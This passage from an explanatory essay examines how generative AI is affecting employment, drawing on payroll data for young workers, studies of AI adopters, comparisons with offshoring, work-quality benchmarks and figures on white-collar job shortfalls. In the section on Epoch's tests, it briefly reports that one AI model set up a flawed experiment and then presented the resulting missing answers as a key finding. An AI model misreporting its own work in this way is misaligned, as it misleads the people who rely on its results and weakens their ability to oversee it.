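American payroll records show employers hiring fewer beginners in the occupations where AI is most useful, the opposite of what one might expect if AI helps beginners most. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the company ADP for payroll. They rank occupations by exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up, and compare the top two fifths with the rest.

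Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the other occupations. If the exposed occupations had grown as fast as the others, they would now employ 110 young people for every 100 in 2022. They employ 89, which is 19% fewer. In July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment grew by 6% across the whole sample and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. As telephone companies had done with operators, firms mostly cut back by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Base pay hasn't diverged.

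This is awkward for the claim that knowing the tool protects workers. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) reviews studies from several countries in which younger workers were consistently more likely to use generative AI at work. If the claim were right, workers in their early twenties ought to be the safest. But their difficulty is mostly in getting hired, rather than in losing jobs to colleagues who use AI better, and an employer that has stopped filling junior posts may never find out how good an applicant is with AI.

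Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down, which is most of what a graduate brings to a first job. Experienced staff also know things they learned on the job, such as which customer always pays late. AI makes this knowledge more useful, because they can now get the routine parts of the work done without a junior. That could explain why beginners gain most in experiments but still lose out in hiring. The experiments gave AI to beginners who already had a job to do, while an employer who is hiring can give it to a senior colleague instead.

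#### Handing work over or working with AI

The study also separates occupations by how people use AI. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has classified many conversations by whether users hand over a task completely or work through it with the chatbot. Young people's employment has fallen in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. In occupations where they mostly work with the chatbot, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

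This is the most encouraging result for the tool-user claim, but it describes occupations rather than individual workers. A young bookkeeper who uses Claude to learn the trade is still in an occupation where others use it to do the bookkeeping. The contrast may also be fragile, since *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in public employment data it depends on how researchers account for trends that began earlier.

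Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these results as early indicators, not as proof that AI caused the decline. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. But it persists when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, so neither a slump in tech nor expensive borrowing explains all of it.

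#### How much the missing job losses show

Total employment has not fallen, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, point out that American workers spent only 4 to 6% of their hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. The workers reported saving 1.4 to 2.2% of their hours, or a little over 20 minutes for each hour they used AI.

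Meng and Chen then find that employment data cannot rule out the possibility that employers turned all of this saved time into job cuts. That outcome would score 0.36 on their scale in the main comparison, and the data rule out only scores above 0.39. The calculation assumes that all occupations respond to AI in the same way, which is unlikely. Even in the worst case, only about 2% of employment would have been lost so far, because people have saved so little time.

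### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

A direct test of whether AI users are more likely to keep their jobs would compare people in the same occupation who do and don't use AI. But people who try a new tool first tend to differ from their colleagues in other ways. Henseke analysed a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries by Eurofound, an EU agency, and found that AI use rose more steeply with exposure among graduates and among people with a say in how their workplace was run. Both groups may have safer jobs whether or not they use AI.

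Imagine 1,000 workers in one occupation, of whom 400 are keen and 600 are not. Over a few years, 95% of the keen workers and 85% of the others keep their jobs, whether or not they adopt AI. But 300 of the keen workers adopt it, compared with only 100 of the others.

| | Keen workers | Other workers | Total | Still employed | Share who kept their job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 300 | 100 | 400 | 370 | 92.5% |
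| Non-adopters | 100 | 500 | 600 | 520 | 86.7% |

Adopters appear nearly six percentage points more likely to keep their jobs, even though the tool had no effect on whether they did. This is the same bias as in the pencil example. The bias can also make the tool look harmful if people take up AI because their jobs are already in danger, as some freelancers seem to have done.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked their answers to Danish government records of each person's monthly earnings and hours. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how earnings and hours changed for adopters and similar non-adopters after chatbots arrived. This method removes the effect of lasting differences in keenness between the two groups, but it could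 still mislead if the adopters' careers had begun to speed up at the same time.

Two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable gain in earnings or hours for workers who had adopted chatbots, and they ruled out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. They found no advantage even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains in productivity. This is fairly strong evidence that using a chatbot hadn't yet given workers an advantage over those who didn't, because keen early adopters would normally make a tool look better than it is.

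The study is less informative about the future. An earlier version, *Large Language Models* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average time saved at only 3%, so employers had little to reward. The records also stop in December 2024, and AI systems can do far more now.

Workers who adopted chatbots changed occupation more often than those who didn't. They moved mostly into IT support and office work, where employers don't insist on a particular qualification, and tended to choose occupations that paid better and had more use for chatbots. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. Chatbots may have helped them do work they hadn't trained for, which would be a benefit of learning the tool. But ambitious people are more likely both to try a chatbot and to look for a better job, and people often change jobs because they are offered more money.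 Too few adopters switched to raise average earnings for adopters as a whole.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations has declined in Denmark as well as in the United States, but Danish records show that workplaces that encouraged chatbots cut it no more than others did. Something other than AI may therefore be responsible for the declines. Alternatively, AI could be reducing hiring even at firms that don't use it, either because they expect to need fewer people soon or because they are losing business to firms that use it, as French manufacturers without robots did.

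Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger reached a different result for the United States in 2025. They identified adopters as companies that had advertised for people to build generative AI into their operations, and found that these companies then hired fewer junior staff than others did. Humlum and Vestergaard note that job advertisements are a rough guide to who uses AI. But a company that hires a specialist to build AI into its systems may want software to take over whole tasks, whereas the Danish employers were mostly encouraging existing staff to use a chatbot.

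## How far outsourcing is a guide to AI

A company that wants software to take over a whole task faces many of the same decisions as a company outsourcing it to Bangalore. In both cases, someone has to separate the task from the rest of the job, write down what a good result looks like, provide the background information and check the finished work.

### What carries over

*Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, a 2024 essay on Gwern.net, suggests that people who can't find a use for AI ask whether they could hand a task to someone who worked for free but had no memory of them and could only use email. If not, the difficulty lies in handing over the task, and a cleverer AI won't necessarily remove it. The essayist couldn't delegate even a short piece about why cats bite, because a helper would have needed years of notes, a feel for the writer's style and a knowledge of how the website worked.

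The amount of work people give to AI is therefore a poor measure of what it can do. AI may be of little use to someone for years because it lacks context, and then suddenly replace them once it has that context.

Cappelli (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction*, reports research finding that the biggest cost in workplaces that had introduced AI was the staff time spent fitting the software to the organisation and keeping it up to date. Most of that cost came before any saving. The German financial company that offshored its software projects to India had much the same experience.

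Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, also points out that programmers spend as much as 70% of their time on things other than programming. If AI takes over the reports that take up a fifth of a school principal's time, the school still needs a principal. But this mostly protects workers who are the only person doing their job for an employer, unlike call-centre agents.

Sometimes AI and outsourcing are the same thing. *Don't Be Fooled* (Vertesi, 2024) gives the example of Amazon shops where customers could take their shopping and leave without paying at a till. The Information reported that workers in India were reviewing camera footage to produce the receipts. Amazon disputed this, saying the workers mostly labelled footage to improve the system.

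Ordinary outsourcing has continued alongside AI. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises a World Bank report that found trade links between South Asian suppliers and American customers had grown faster in industries more exposed to AI.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Offshoring tends to get more expensive as it grows, because clients compete for the same workers. Pay surveys from the mid-2000s put salary growth in India at around 14% a year. Take an Indian developer who earns an eighth of an American's salary. If Indian pay rises by 14% a year and American pay by 3%, the Indian developer earns about a third of the American's salary ten years later. (Raises in India did slow down after that, and new graduates stayed cheap.)

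AI, by contrast, has become cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or roughly 13-fold a year. On this evidence, Cappelli's doubt in February that AI would inevitably get cheaper was too pessimistic. The best models are still fairly expensive, though. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

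A supplier in Bangalore also had to find and train its programmers. Indian software employment grew by about 35% a year, which is very fast for an industry that depends on hiring people, but it still took more than two years to double. A company with a working AI agent can start a second copy immediately if it can get the computing power. Epoch estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents based on the strongest models. Working nonstop, those agents would supply as many hours of work as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Nobody knows whether there will be demand for that many.

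AI could become more expensive for a time if demand outgrew the supply of chips, much as Indian programmers became more expensive. But that supply is growing quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of new computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months.

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, build this difference into a model of how a firm assigns a task. In simplified form,

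cost of AI per use = development cost / number of uses + running cost + allowance for risk.

If a system costs $1 million to develop and $1 per use to run, the total cost per use is $101 over 10,000 uses and $1.10 over 10 million. Human call agents spend as long on the ten-millionth call as on the first, so the labour cost per call doesn't fall in the same way. The firm also has to allow for the risk of unreliable output, regulatory breaches and damage to its reputation, which can make AI the more expensive choice even when the software costs almost nothing.

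In the model's basic version, the firm gives the whole task to AI or to people, whichever is cheaper, so a small drop in AI's cost can move the task all at once. If AI's cost keeps falling while the human cost stays the same, the task never goes back. Offshored work often did go back, as when Dell returned its business customers' calls to North America. Klarna's partial retreat from its chatbot shows that a firm can misjudge the quality of AI's work at the start, a possibility the model leaves out.

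Offshore workers also earn and spend. Germany lost fewer factory jobs to China than the United States did because it exported much more to China. The money firms spend on AI goes to AI companies, chipmakers and data-centre builders. They spend it too, but a displaced copywriter is unlikely to find work supplying them.

Finally, AI improves faster than a supplier's staff can. The Dutch software company's Indian team took three years to become as cheap per hour as the company's own staff. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of using a computer for office tasks, taking about 40 minutes per task, while an earlier model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Every customer can have such an improvement on the day of release, though they all get the same new faults with it.

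### Is AI the cheaper but worse producer?

AI still does a good deal of office work worse than people do. But it has become much less safe to assume that its work is worse, as those who say AI repeats outsourcing usually do.

Epoch tested AI on its own employees' jobs. The first round, in October, gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models met 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee's work. They count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those pieces if a person had submitted them.

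Some of the faults were hard to see. In a trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A manager who didn't know how the experiment worked could easily have believed it.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. But Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, even though it roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of general ability. A buyer who chose between them by their benchmark scores would have missed a large difference in quality.

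These averages probably understate how much work AI can do. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop tasks once AI can do them well, their results will keep showing AI falling short.

Other tests give very different scores, mostly because they cover different work. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare AI's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts in 71% of comparisons, at less than 1% of their cost. Two months earlier, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept.

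Both results are about a year old and come from much weaker models than today's. By November 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) was describing AI as able to complete entire remote-work projects unassisted. But the contrast between the two results is still useful. GDPval supplies a full brief and the files needed for one well-defined piece of work, while a freelance project may involve several kinds of file and a good deal of interpretation. Offshore programmers also did best with clear specifications.

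The same pattern holds among newer tests. Mercor, which sells its services to AI companies, reports a best score of 75.5% in its *APEX Benchmarks*, on tasks from banking, law and consulting that would take a person several hours. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% in early November on a test built from difficult work in fields such as chip design and trading.

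METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes on 50% of attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, on mainly software tasks with checkable answers. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

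The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

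AI does worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful.

#### Why checking costs more than the AI

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the price of Fable 5.2 as $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) read and $40 per million written. Suppose a task takes a person 20 hours at $50 an hour, or $1,000. If the model reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000, an attempt costs $24.

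A client who needs a correct result has to check each attempt and try again after a failure. The table gives the average cost of one correct result, assuming that a person paid $50 an hour does the checking and catches every mistake.

| Time to check each attempt | AI right half the time | Same, with AI 13 times cheaper | AI right nine times in ten, at today's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (automatic check) | $48 | $4 | $27 |
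| 4 hours | $448 | $404 | $249 |
| 10 hours | $1,048 | $1,004 | $582 |

When checking the AI's work takes ten hours, using AI costs more than having the person do it. Even a huge fall in the AI's price barely reduces that cost, but a more reliable model cuts it by nearly half. AI could therefore become much cheaper than a person for this kind of work even if its price stays the same.

### When AI is better as well as cheaper

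Learning to use AI can stop protecting workers even before AI alone matches the quality of their work. In the earlier worked example, skilled producers who adopted AI charged 20 for work of quality 1, while AI alone charged 1 for work of quality 0.5, and the skilled producers kept 62% of buyers. If AI alone improves to 0.8, the cut-off rises to 19 / 0.2 = 95, and they keep 5%. At 0.81 they lose their last buyers, although AI's work is still nearly a fifth worse than theirs. They could lower their price, but against AI of quality 0.9 they would have to cut it from 20 to 6 to keep half the market.

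Once AI alone is as good as the worker with AI, buyers who can judge quality have no reason to pay extra for the worker. The cheaper producer then gets the work, as claimed, but the warning about lower quality no longer applies. Hand spinners were in this position when machines began to make stronger cotton thread for less.

The tool-user claim holds only where a person still adds something to what the AI does alone. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists became no more accurate on average when they saw the AI's predictions, but METR's staff would have added a great deal to the tests that AI designed for them. Where people no longer improve the result, the only tool user left is the person who decides what to ask for, and that may well be the client.

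Workers could keep their jobs for a while after AI becomes better at them if clients can't judge the quality of the work. For example, a client who can't judge a translation may keep paying a translator with a good reputation even after AI translates better. Licences and rules about who must sign a document can also protect workers, whether or not these requirements still make anybody safer.

### Jobs built around satisfactory work

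Employers may also change the jobs that people keep. In the model by Fahn and colleagues, AI leads firms to settle for passable work, which can hurt the firms.

Careful effort always succeeds, while minimal effort succeeds with probability q. The firm pays only for success, so to make careful effort worthwhile it must pay at least

(cost of careful effort − cost of minimal effort) / (1 − q).

AI widens the gap between the two costs, so the firm has to pay the worker more. Suppose success is worth 100 to the firm, minimal effort succeeds 60% of the time, and the worker has no better offer elsewhere.

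| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the worker of careful effort | 20 | 18 |
| Cost to the worker of minimal effort | 10 | 1 |
| Pay needed to get careful effort | 25 | 42.5 |
| Firm's profit from careful work | 75 | 57.5 |
| Firm's profit from minimal work | 50 | 59 |

Before AI, the firm pays for careful work and earns 75. With AI, accepting minimal work becomes more profitable than paying for careful work, but the firm earns only 59. The worker's pay used to be worth 5 more than the effort and now only makes up for it, so both the firm and the worker are worse off. This can still happen because each worker gains by quietly using AI while the pay scheme stays unchanged.

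Nobody has yet shown that firms are redesigning jobs in this way on any scale. The closest example is post-editing in translation, but agencies pay less for it partly because they expect it to take less time, so the lower rates alone don't prove that agencies have lowered their standards.

### White-collar jobs in 2026

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, take these figures from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say employers never hired the missing workers,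 rather than laying them off.

The shortfall of 1.5 million depends heavily on the assumed trend in white-collar employment. If employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly than that trend after 2019 anyway, about three quarters of the shortfall would disappear. The timing also makes it hard to attribute the whole shortfall to AI, because April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release and few firms could have reorganised around it by then. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom.

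Job advertisements give slightly more direct evidence of AI's effect. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. That fits the payroll records of young workers, although the industries that use AI most, such as technology, had also hired unusually heavily during the pandemic.

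Unemployment shows no sign of a crisis. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November but that the unemployment rate fell to 4.03%, its lowest since January 2025. This doesn't rule out displacement, since young women who would once have become telephone operators mostly found other work, some of it lower paid.

Executives mostly report small effects. In an international survey that Orrell summarises, 78% of firms used AI, but executives put its net effect on employment over the previous three years at close to zero. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two McKinsey surveys. In the first, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and in the next, 14% said it had. Executives may overlook posts they never opened, so these answers could be too low.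 Companies' announcements, however, can overstate AI's effect. Cappelli thinks many layoffs that firms blamed on AI were at best made in the hope that it would replace the workers, and Sam Altman has called this kind of claim "AI washing".

In the four years since ChatGPT's release, the shortfall in white-collar jobs has averaged about 375,000 a year. By the cautious estimate, Chinese imports eliminated about 140,000 factory jobs a year between 2000 and 2007. AI would need to have caused a little over a third of the shortfall to match that pace, and about two thirds to match the pace Forrester forecast for service offshoring. Job losses in the occupations easiest to offshore never came close to Forrester's forecast. Nobody yet knows how much of the white-collar shortfall AI has caused.
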